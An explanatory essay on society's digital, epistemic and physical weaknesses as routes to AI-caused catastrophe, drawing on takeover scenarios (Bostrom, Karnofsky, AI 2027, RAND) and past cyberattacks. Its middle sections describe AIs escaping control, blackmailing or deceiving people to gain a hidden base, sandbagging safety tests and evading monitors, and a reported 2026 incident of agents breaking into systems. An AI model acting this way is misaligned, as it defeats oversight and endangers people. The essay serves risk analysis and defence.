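# Hacking, persuasion and physical attack as routes by which AI could cause large-scale harm

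## What it means to treat society's weaknesses as the route to harm

Many researchers and lawmakers think artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause large-scale harm, either because somebody uses one as a weapon or because one acts in ways its makers did not want. To do so, a system has to break into other computers, mislead people, or help somebody damage machines, infrastructure or human bodies. These routes mostly depend on weaknesses that society already has, such as buggy software, employees who trust a familiar voice, and laboratory suppliers that never check who their customers are.

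Much of the effort to make AI safe goes into the AI itself. Safety work can also start from society's weaknesses, by asking how serious they are, how much depends on them and which ones people could repair.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as used here, come from the study of floods, earthquakes and storms. *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide on the United Nations website PreventionWeb, separates a hazard from the conditions that leave people vulnerable and exposed to it. A hazard is a source of possible harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, an institution or a population that an attack or a failure can exploit. Exposure is how much of what people depend on lies within the hazard's reach. The glossary of UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* treats disaster risk as a function of all three, so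 a change in any of them can change the risk.

Suppose a river rises four metres after a week of rain. It runs past two towns, each protected by a levee, an earth bank that keeps the water off low ground. The upstream town inspects its levee every spring, and the levee holds. In the downstream town, burrowing animals have hollowed out the levee and the council has put off the repair for years. That levee collapses, and the water floods a street of houses, the hospital and the substation that supplies both towns with electricity. Both towns faced the same hazard, the high river. The vulnerability was the hollow levee. The exposure was everything that stood behind that levee or depended on it, including the upstream town's electricity supply, so the upstream town lost power even though it stayed dry. If there had been only pasture behind the hollow levee, the losses would have been some fences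 and a few sheep.

PreventionWeb counts human activity among the hazards, so the scheme applies fairly easily to AI, with an AI system or a person using one as the hazard. Unlike the rain, this hazard is one people can reduce by changing the system or deciding who uses it. Such measures are model-level safeguards: training the system to refuse dangerous requests, filtering dangerous material out of its training data, or restricting its release. Hardening means reducing a vulnerability in the world, as the downstream council should have done.

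The comparison with floods is imperfect because an AI system with a goal may respond to a repair by looking for another weakness, as a thief who finds one door bolted tries the next. Fixing one weakness therefore achieves little if another is just as easy to exploit.

Attackers also weigh costs, which AI changes. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI systems can do some tasks more cheaply than people, and that users can scale up the work by adding computing power or making copies. They expected that more people would be able to carry out familiar attacks, at a faster rate and against more targets, including some that had never been worth the trouble. A small clinic with bad software may have been safe for years because no criminal could profit from spending a week on it. If AI cuts that week to a few minutes of computing, the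 clinic is in danger even though its software is the same.

The same tools help defenders, since a program that finds software flaws is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them. The offence–defence balance describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing that attack. Brundage and colleagues analysed where this balance might settle in the long run but did not claim to have resolved the question.

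### Three domains

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that 26 researchers wrote after a 2017 workshop in Oxford, is a natural starting point for sorting society's weaknesses by kind. It divides the subject into digital, physical and political security. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, meaning whether secrets stay secret, data stay correct and services keep running. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out just policies by legitimate means.

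The digital domain includes software, networks, and the data and services that run on them. Many of its vulnerabilities are mistakes in code. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, a correction to the program, and the flaw then remains only on machines where the patch hasn't been installed. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Zero-days are more alarming, but attackers often don't need them. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that most users remained vulnerable to simple attacks on unpatched systems.

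The physical domain includes infrastructure, weapons, machines and human bodies. Brundage and colleagues' discussion of this domain was mostly about drones, robots and driverless cars. Disease also belongs in it, because even if a computer helps somebody design or grow a pathogen, that person still has to handle physical materials, and the pathogen harms people's bodies. Many of the defences are physical too, such as vaccines, ventilation and controls on who can obtain dangerous samples.

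Industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and generators, link the digital domain to the physical one. An intruder who gains control of such a system may be able to flood a street or black out a district remotely.

The third domain needs a wider name than "political". Brundage and colleagues placed propaganda, fabricated video and automated surveillance under political security, but put tricking individuals under digital security because criminals so often use it to get into computers. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a particular person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague.

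The epistemic domain covers the ways in which people and institutions form beliefs and reach decisions. Attacks on it need not involve politics or a software flaw. For example, a clerk might transfer a company's money after a phone call that perfectly imitates the director's voice, because the call exploits how the clerk decides what to believe. Similarly, depositors might empty a sound bank because of a rumour, or an officer might mistake a false alarm for a missile attack. Surveillance fits the domain less neatly than propaganda does, and belongs mainly where fear of being watched stops people from saying what they know.

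Brundage and colleagues warned that their own categories overlap, and a short fictional scenario in their report shows how. Jackie manages a security robot that the manufacturer guarantees to be hack-proof. An AI system finds from her public profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a sale at a hobby shop near her house, asks for the brochure and opens it. The brochure contains malicious code that copies her password the next time she logs in to the robot's controls, and somebody will soon buy the password and take over the robot. The manufacturer's guarantee may have been sound. The attack persuades Jackie to open a file, then uses her computer to steal the password that gives control of a machine guarding a building.

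Where the weakness lies and where the harm occurs are therefore separate questions. A study that considers only the damage would classify the case of Jackie's robot as a physical attack and recommend a better robot, even if the weakness lay elsewhere.

### Accident and misuse

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about, while an accident is harm that no one intended. Brundage and colleagues covered only deliberate attacks and left unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety. This division makes sense for assigning blame but is less useful for finding weaknesses, because the same weakness can expose society to both attacks and accidents.

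In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) describe how researchers altered an image of a stop sign so slightly that a person would not notice, and a program trained to recognise traffic signs classified it as a yield sign. Someone could try the same on a real road with stickers or paint. Whittlestone and Clarke also point out that severe weather could make the vision systems of driverless cars fail, and that many cars might then crash at once.

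The saboteur and the storm both cause harm through the same vulnerability, a vision system that fails on sights a human driver could handle. In both cases, every car on the road that runs the same software is exposed. A car would be safer against both if it also checked a stored map for the junctions where it has to stop.

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). If an agent pursues an aim its makers did not want, it may probe for weak points and change its approach when one fails, which a flood or storm cannot do. The resulting harm is an accident because no person intended it, but it looks like an attack to the computer's owner. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reports that this happened in 2026, when agents built by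 Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI slipped out of control and broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to American and Australian businesses and public bodies.

The opening findings of California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies the same threshold of harm to both.

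### How large is large-scale

That threshold is the lowest of three in common use. California's law covers any single incident in which an AI model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's first version of a similar law set the threshold at 100 people. The state then switched to California's figure. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted the same numbers for a study of AI-enabled terrorism.

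The next level of harm is ten million deaths, which Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses to mark a global catastrophe. The highest level is human extinction. Sotala also remarks in passing that the danger from an AI's skill at biological warfare would depend on the world's defences against it.

Ten million deaths is 200,000 times fifty, while the world's population is only about 800 times ten million. Proof that an AI system could help kill fifty people is therefore weak evidence that it could help kill ten million, unless the harm can spread, as a contagious disease does. Extinction would require still more, because the harm would have to reach people on remote islands and in villages that no power cut could hurt.

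The legal threshold is also limited in the kinds of harm it covers. California's definition lists three sorts of conduct by a model: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of its developer or user. Fraud and extortion can qualify as crimes, but the list leaves out mass deception that stops short of a crime. New York's text has the same list and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. A false report that wiped $50 billion off the stock market would not meet the financial test on that loss alone. The laws use deaths, injuries and lost property as measures because courts can count them, but these measures are a poor guide to how much harm could come through the epistemic domain.

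### What the evidence has to settle

Anyone who approaches AI risk by looking at society's weaknesses has to ask which domain is most exposed and which defences to favour as a result.

The number of weaknesses in a domain is a poor guide to its exposure unless we also know how much depends on each one and whether the damage can be undone. Software is full of flaws, but an organisation with good backups can restore its files in days. Few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, but the deaths it caused would be irreversible. It also matters how much the AI contributes, which researchers call uplift, meaning the increase in what a person can do with AI over what they could do without it. If a criminal could already have done the same damage with a search engine and a few hours' work, the uplift is close to zero, however bad the damage.

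Defenders choose largely between putting safeguards on the model and making potential targets harder to attack, and the choice depends partly on how developers release their systems. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and control all access to it. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Belfer Center study, told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control access can combine many safeguards into a strong defence, while open-weight models are hard to safeguard at all. He estimated that retraining one to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most.

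The main attraction of hardening is that a patched hospital computer, for example, resists a given attack whichever AI model is used and whether or not a human attacker is involved. But the work is slow and spread among millions of owners, many of whom have neither the money nor much reason to hurry. It also depends on defenders finding the important weaknesses before an AI system does, which becomes less plausible as systems become more capable.

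## How catastrophe scenarios depend on hacking, persuasion and physical access

Defenders can look for important weaknesses by taking the catastrophe scenarios that AI researchers have written and asking what each step would need. If an AI takes control of a power station in one scenario, perhaps it exploited a flaw in the software, deceived an engineer with a forged message, or was given the password by a manager because it ran the turbines so well. The scenario can show which weaknesses a catastrophe would depend on, and whether the AI could still succeed if one of them were repaired, though it doesn't prove that any of this will happen.

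The most detailed scenarios describe people losing control of an AI rather than using one as a weapon. Unlike a human attacker, an AI acting against its makers' wishes doesn't start with hands, a bank account or somewhere to work. It has to acquire these things or do without them, which gives defenders more chances to stop it.

### The abilities an AI would need

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises their uses. Social manipulation would win the AI supporters and help it escape human control. Hacking would also help it escape, and would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Research into new technology could provide weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for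 all of this. The AI would also need to be good at making itself more intelligent and at using strategy to reach distant goals despite opposition.

Manipulation and hacking work only if there are people who can be fooled or flaws to exploit, whereas an AI could invent machines or earn money even in a society without such weaknesses. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so better defences could stop a given level of hacking skill from counting as one.

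In his takeover story, though, defenders have little time. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Eventually it does most of that work and rapidly gains whatever abilities it lacked. It then prepares in secret, behaving well and escaping from human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. Society's weaknesses hardly matter until the secret preparation begins, and by then the AI is so far ahead that patching a few servers might make no difference.

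The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence brings power as reliably as Bostrom suggested. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous physical power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase, before humans appeared, had no such effect. Bostrom also compared a superintelligent computer and humans to a man and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the computer were more like an elephant, which is much cleverer than a mouse but doesn't rule mice. If Davis is right, an AI's power depends heavily on what it can gain access to, and defences matter more than Bostrom's argument suggests.

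Sotala thinks that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it had certain "crucial capabilities". He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but allows that there are others. He points out that the danger from biological warfare depends on the world's defences, and the same is true of the other two. A mediocre hacker, for example, is a serious threat to a hospital that runs ten-year-old software. At the extreme, Sotala notes, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal would need only human-level intelligence to start a world war.

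He also questions whether an AI would wait until it was sure of winning. If several AIs were preparing to take over, each might strike early, even with a slim chance of success, in case another moved first. Such an attack could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed. Hardening looks more useful in this case than in Bostrom's, since defences that would only delay a superintelligence might defeat an AI that attacked too soon.

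### Hundreds of millions of AIs without bodies

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could be dangerous because so many copies could run at once. He imagined an AI, built around 2036, that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

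Karnofsky uses an analogy to explain how AI systems could hurt people without having bodies. He asks readers to picture a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing quickly, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we'd be right to worry about them.

The obvious defence is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place to run servers and later factories where nobody could shut them down. He suggests several ways of getting one:

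- The AIs could recruit people by deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. On paper the headquarters would belong to a human being, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. This uses weaknesses in the epistemic domain, helped by landlords and hosting companies that ask few questions.
- They could exploit security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and make it look as if they were hard at work on the company's business. Karnofsky's impression is that such holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them.
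- If armed forces had already put AIs in charge of drones and other equipment, the AIs could use these to defend a piece of territory, or could bargain with a government for its help.

An AI that failed at hacking, persuasion or gaining physical access could try another of these routes or combine them. If it established a headquarters, it could make money and develop weapons there, and become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

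The argument depends on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons to later essays. Many companies and governments would have AI, and some people expect this to create a balance of power. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs side with one another, what matters is their total number and resources compared with ours. If they don't, large numbers of AIs can help the defenders, since a company with a million loyal copies could set them all to looking for security holes and suspicious tenants.

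### From trusted adviser to biological attack

An AI may also not need to break out. Sotala lists reasons why owners might free it: profit, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, such as when the owner is dying and hopes the AI can help. An AI could even be in charge while still confined, because few managers would risk their jobs by ignoring a company's AI adviser that had never been wrong.

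*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most elaborate version of this idea. It was written after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people. Everybody dies in one of the story's two endings, called the "race" ending.

In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Researchers find signs that it is working against them. For example, it does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The table shows what happens from that vote to the end of the story.

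| What happens in *AI 2027* | What makes it possible | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | Inconclusive evidence and fear of losing to China | Epistemic |
| Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims | Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and its human and AI monitors can't fully follow its research | Digital and epistemic |
| Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials | Its advice is excellent, and officials talk to it for hours a day | Epistemic |
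| The armed forces deploy Agent-5, which also directs new factories | Its warnings about Chinese weapons, and special zones where governments waive regulations | Epistemic and physical |
| The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor | People take a bargain between the AIs for a peace treaty | Epistemic |
| In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone | A dozen pathogens that infect people without early symptoms, and robots that can replace human workers | Physical |

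The last attack begins with the release of pathogens in major cities. After they have silently infected nearly everybody, a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and elsewhere.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 could hack almost anything but hardly ever needs to. It mostly follows the rules, and would blackmail an official only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. By 2030, governments have given it factories, drones and permission to expand, so perfectly secure computer networks might not have saved anyone. The missing safeguard was a way for a committee to act on a serious but unproven warning.

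The plot of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on extraordinary persuasion, because its AI system, Agent-5, gains influence mainly by being useful. The scenario includes a note that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team weakly predicted superhuman persuasion to be possible, but that the story wouldn't change much without it. An experiment showing that AI is no more persuasive than a skilled human would therefore be reassuring about some dangers, but not much about this one.

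Hacking matters more in Alexander's account of the years before a takeover. He expects it to frighten governments before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, because AI was improving especially fast at programming, hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thinks this order could help protect people from biological attack, since governments alarmed by hacking might have rules in place by the time AI mastered making bioweapons.

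The final step, in which a pathogen infects most of humanity unnoticed, works only if nobody has built good enough systems for detecting and stopping disease. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has criticised the scenario for underrating such defences.

### What it would take to kill everyone

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The researchers started from human extinction as the outcome, which ruled out lesser harms such as global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill us and examined whether it could do so through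 nuclear war, disease or the heating of the atmosphere.

The passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describe three ways an AI could contribute to a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda about an enemy or with forged technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive, because there would be too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland and the fires would put less ash into the sky than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

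Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, and an AI might spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves, and keep its own machines running when the power supply failed, as it almost certainly would once the people who maintain it were dying. The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

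The heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic humans produce in a year, would make the planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on a huge scale without inspectors noticing.

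In all three cases, the team thought an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and be able to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", meaning that some actor, human or artificial, would have to be trying to cause extinction. As this report uses the term, extinction would still be an accident if the AI causing it had adopted that aim against its makers' wishes. Vermeer accepts that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

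The AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* meets the four conditions in a sensible order. It wins people's trust, uses that trust to gain control of factories, and builds a robot economy that can run without humans before it releases the pathogens. It also has drones to kill the survivors, the step RAND found most difficult.

Critics of the RAND study objected to its use of human extinction as the threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everybody. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could take centuries to kill us all, or could leave us alive and powerless. The critics also saw no reason a very capable AI would limit itself to the three methods the RAND team had thought of.

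The objection about control is strong. An AI that keeps people alive can keep them working in the power stations, so it doesn't need to be able to survive without them. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. An AI would need a substitute for that army, such as robots, human followers or a believable threat, so control still depends on physical access and persuasion. Nobody can list the methods of a superhuman mind, but this applies to every scenario, including the frightening ones, so it doesn't help anyone decide which weakness to repair.

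A person who misuses AI can supply some of what the AI lacks. Somebody who wants to start an epidemic already has the objective and can do the physical work. If the aim is to kill thousands or millions of people, the AI no longer has to survive without human maintainers, because most of them would still be alive. RAND's four conditions are therefore a poor guide to harms smaller than extinction, for which an attacker may need little more than technical help and access to the right materials.

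Misuse can also turn into an accident. A government might release a self-copying AI program to wreck one company's computers. A few copies could develop a fault and lose their list of permitted targets. Without that limit, they would spread furthest, and a month later they could be in hospitals on the other side of the world, which the government never meant to harm. All the copies would depend on the same unpatched software to spread.

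### Catastrophe without a single strike

Other accounts describe a gradual catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event, like the release of the pathogens in *AI 2027*. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

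The philosopher Adam Bales has written about AI and polycrisis, a situation in which several crises make one another worse. Suppose criminals use AI to shut down hospital computers during a bad flu epidemic. Forged recordings of health officials circulate at the same time, so people stop believing real announcements and fewer get vaccinated. Staff fall ill, including the technicians restoring the computers. Any one of these problems would be manageable in an ordinary winter, but together they might not be, and nobody involved would have intended mass death, let alone extinction.

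The harm can also make the next disaster worse. Sotala suggests that an out-of-control AI would do more damage during "global turbulence", his term for a period when institutions are under strain and long-term planning is difficult. Similarly, a RAND report quoted by The Sociable says that a first catastrophe would leave fewer people, who would be far more vulnerable to the next one. It adds that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

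In the slowest scenario, which Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them, until the systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the arrangement to undo it. This scenario doesn't require an attack or any increase in vulnerability. Exposure grows as AI systems can affect more of what people need, until an ordinary malfunction could cause damage that once required a deliberate attack.

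Karnofsky is sceptical that social problems such as misinformation and unemployment could end civilisation. He argues that civilisation did not seem to come very close to collapse in the past century or so, despite world wars and drastic changes in how people live and communicate. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that misinformation will cause a collapse. It is a weaker answer to the gradual takeover, in which people lose control of a civilisation that still works quite well.

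Slow scenarios are harder to test than fast ones, because a forecast that many small harms will add up to something terrible has no date on which it can be checked. *AI 2027* gives dates and quantities, such as a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, so readers can see where it goes wrong. Slow harm is also difficult for lawmakers to address. California's threshold applies to a single incident, and a long decline might never include one large enough to meet it.

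### Steps that must all succeed, and routes of which one is enough

Details help make a story convincing, but each one makes it less probable. An AI is less likely to kill people with pathogens after a sham treaty than to kill people with pathogens at all. Sotala acknowledges that critics are right to complain of "burdensome details" in the usual takeover story.

Suppose a plan has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has only about a 26% chance of success. If each step has a 50% chance, the figure drops below 2%. This helps defenders, who can stop a plan by blocking any essential step. Reducing one step's chance of working from 80% to 8% makes the whole plan ten times less likely to succeed.

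However, the steps may be less independent than this calculation implies. An AI clever enough to sabotage its overseers' research without leaving proof is probably also clever enough to give officials good advice. Someone who estimates the probability of each step without assuming that the AI has succeeded at the earlier ones will get an overall probability that is too low.

When any one of several routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, blocking one may reduce the overall risk only slightly. If a burglar tries ten doors, each with an independent 5% chance of being unlocked, the chance that at least one opens is about 40%. Locking one of the doors lowers that chance to about 37%.

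The main reply to the complaint about details is that things could go wrong in multiple ways, any one of which could lead to disaster, as Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, explored many other branches and says it isn't particularly attached to the one it published. That scenario's assumption that one company would dominate soon looked doubtful. By the start of 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. A critic who had shown in 2025 that no single company would dominate would have refuted the published scenario without refuting the concern that AI could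 cause a catastrophe.

Still, a long list of scenarios is weak evidence. Forty routes that have no chance of working add up to no chance, and anyone with an afternoon to spare can invent a forty-first. There are also many ways for a plot to fail. An AI preparing in secret has to go undetected by every researcher, inspector and rival, while the defenders may need only one of them to notice. (In *AI 2027* somebody does notice, and the committee votes to carry on.)

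Many routes also share a step. If all ten doors are behind one garden gate that is locked nine nights out of ten, the burglar's chance falls from 40% to 4%, and adding more doors cannot raise it above 10%. In the scenarios of Bostrom, Karnofsky, RAND and *AI 2027*, the AI at some point needs people to help it, believe it or leave it alone. Hacking is easier to replace, since an owner may give the AI access. Guarding human trust could therefore block many routes, but it may be hard to do because an AI can approach millions of people, and a few of the right ones may be enough.

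Some of the physical steps would be harder for an AI to carry out. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the chemical plants needed to make hundreds of megatons of a greenhouse gas would be difficult to hide. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting such gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or a terrorist. These measures would help much less against an AI that had already persuaded governments to let it build the chemical plants.

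## What past attacks and failures show about how far harm spreads

The catastrophe scenarios assume that an attack does enormous damage once it gets past the defences. Past attacks and failures offer a check on that assumption, although none of those below involved advanced AI. In most cases, investigators have worked out which weakness allowed the harm, how far it spread and what ended it.

### Centrifuges and power grids

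Stuxnet, a malicious program that a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in 2010, damaged machinery by taking over the computers that ran it. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control system there had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the program in unknowingly on a removable drive. Stuxnet would switch off the alarms and speed up the centrifuges for 15 minutes, until the rotors were close to flying apart. About a month later, it would switch off the alarms again and slow the centrifuges almost to a halt.

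Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought the malware Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, though they couldn't confirm that the plant used the motor controllers Stuxnet looked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium still rose over the same months. Its centrifuges already broke so often that the designers had allowed for quick replacement. Stuxnet also reached computers far from Iran, but it attacked only where it found enough of those controllers.

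The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid began in May 2014, when Sandworm, a hacking group that researchers attribute to Russian military intelligence, emailed employees of electricity companies an attachment about the railways, and somebody opened it. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) found that the hackers needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. On December 23, 2015 they remotely disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by specialists in industrial security, found that the intruders stole passwords and used remote connections that apparently required only a password. It found no sign that they had exploited a software flaw.

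Staff restored the power within six hours by switching to manual control. But the attackers had also wiped computers and ruined some devices at the substations. Two months later, the American agency CISA said in an alert that the companies were still running under "constrained operations".

A year later, Sandworm prepared for longer but achieved less. Shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, it cut off a substation near Kyiv, and staff restored the supply by hand in 75 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes an analysis by Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company. He thinks the hackers tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from power surges, leaving it at risk when the supply returned. Errors in their code prevented this. Slowik estimated that success could have caused an outage lasting months,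 though other safeguards might have stopped the damage. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the malware's role in the blackout only "possibly true" because the electricity company hadn't confirmed finding it.

Manual operation worked in Ukraine because the switches could still be moved by hand and the companies employed staff who knew how. A company that removes its hand controls to save money, or lets the last people who used them retire, can no longer recover this way. Attackers can also target manual operation. If Slowik is right, the 2016 attackers expected staff to restore power quickly and planned to make the restoration the most dangerous moment.

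### Harm that spreads through shared suppliers

NotPetya, which Sandworm released in June 2017, did far more damage than the grid attacks and took only six months to prepare. The hackers took over the update server of the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. At least one of the company's servers had not been updated since 2013. The hackers sent out a malicious update, which customers' computers installed automatically. NotPetya then copied itself across each organisation's network and destroyed the data on every machine it reached.

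Maschmeyer cites an estimate that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, and puts the cost at about 0.5% of the country's GDP that year. The malware reached organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports a security company's finding that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. NotPetya didn't search the whole internet for new victims, so it mostly hit organisations with some link to the country.

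One such link was the Odessa office of the shipping company Maersk. Most of the damage to Maersk's global network took seven minutes, according to the security chief quoted in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. The company lost 49,000 laptops and both the main and backup versions of the system that controls who can log in. Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired* that one copy of that system survived in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take the office offline. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. TNT Express, a courier company, also fell back on manual work, but Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* reports widespread delays a month after the attack. Sorting an international courier's parcels by hand takes far more people than the company employs, whereas a few crews can close the switches at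 30 substations in an evening.

Maschmeyer uses these cases to argue that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled, but took five years to develop. NotPetya was quick and intense, but its makers lost control of it. They designed their next attack, BadRabbit, to install only if the victim clicked on a fake software update. It took twelve months to prepare and hit only about 200 targets.

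The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payment claims for a large share of American medicine, caused harm far beyond the computers that the hackers entered. According to the HIPAA Journal, criminals got in through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected its systems to contain the intrusion, which also stopped claims processing. Healthcare Finance News reported that 80% of doctors' practices in a survey had lost revenue from unpaid claims. Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025) describes how an IT problem became a shortage of cash for wages and supplies.

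Change's claims service was not fully back until November 2024. UnitedHealth spent $3.1 billion on its response that year, Cybersecurity Dive reports, on top of what doctors and hospitals lost. The theft of data on 192.7 million people cannot be undone. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom to have the data deleted, but the hacker who carried out the attack kept a copy and took it to another gang, which demanded more money.

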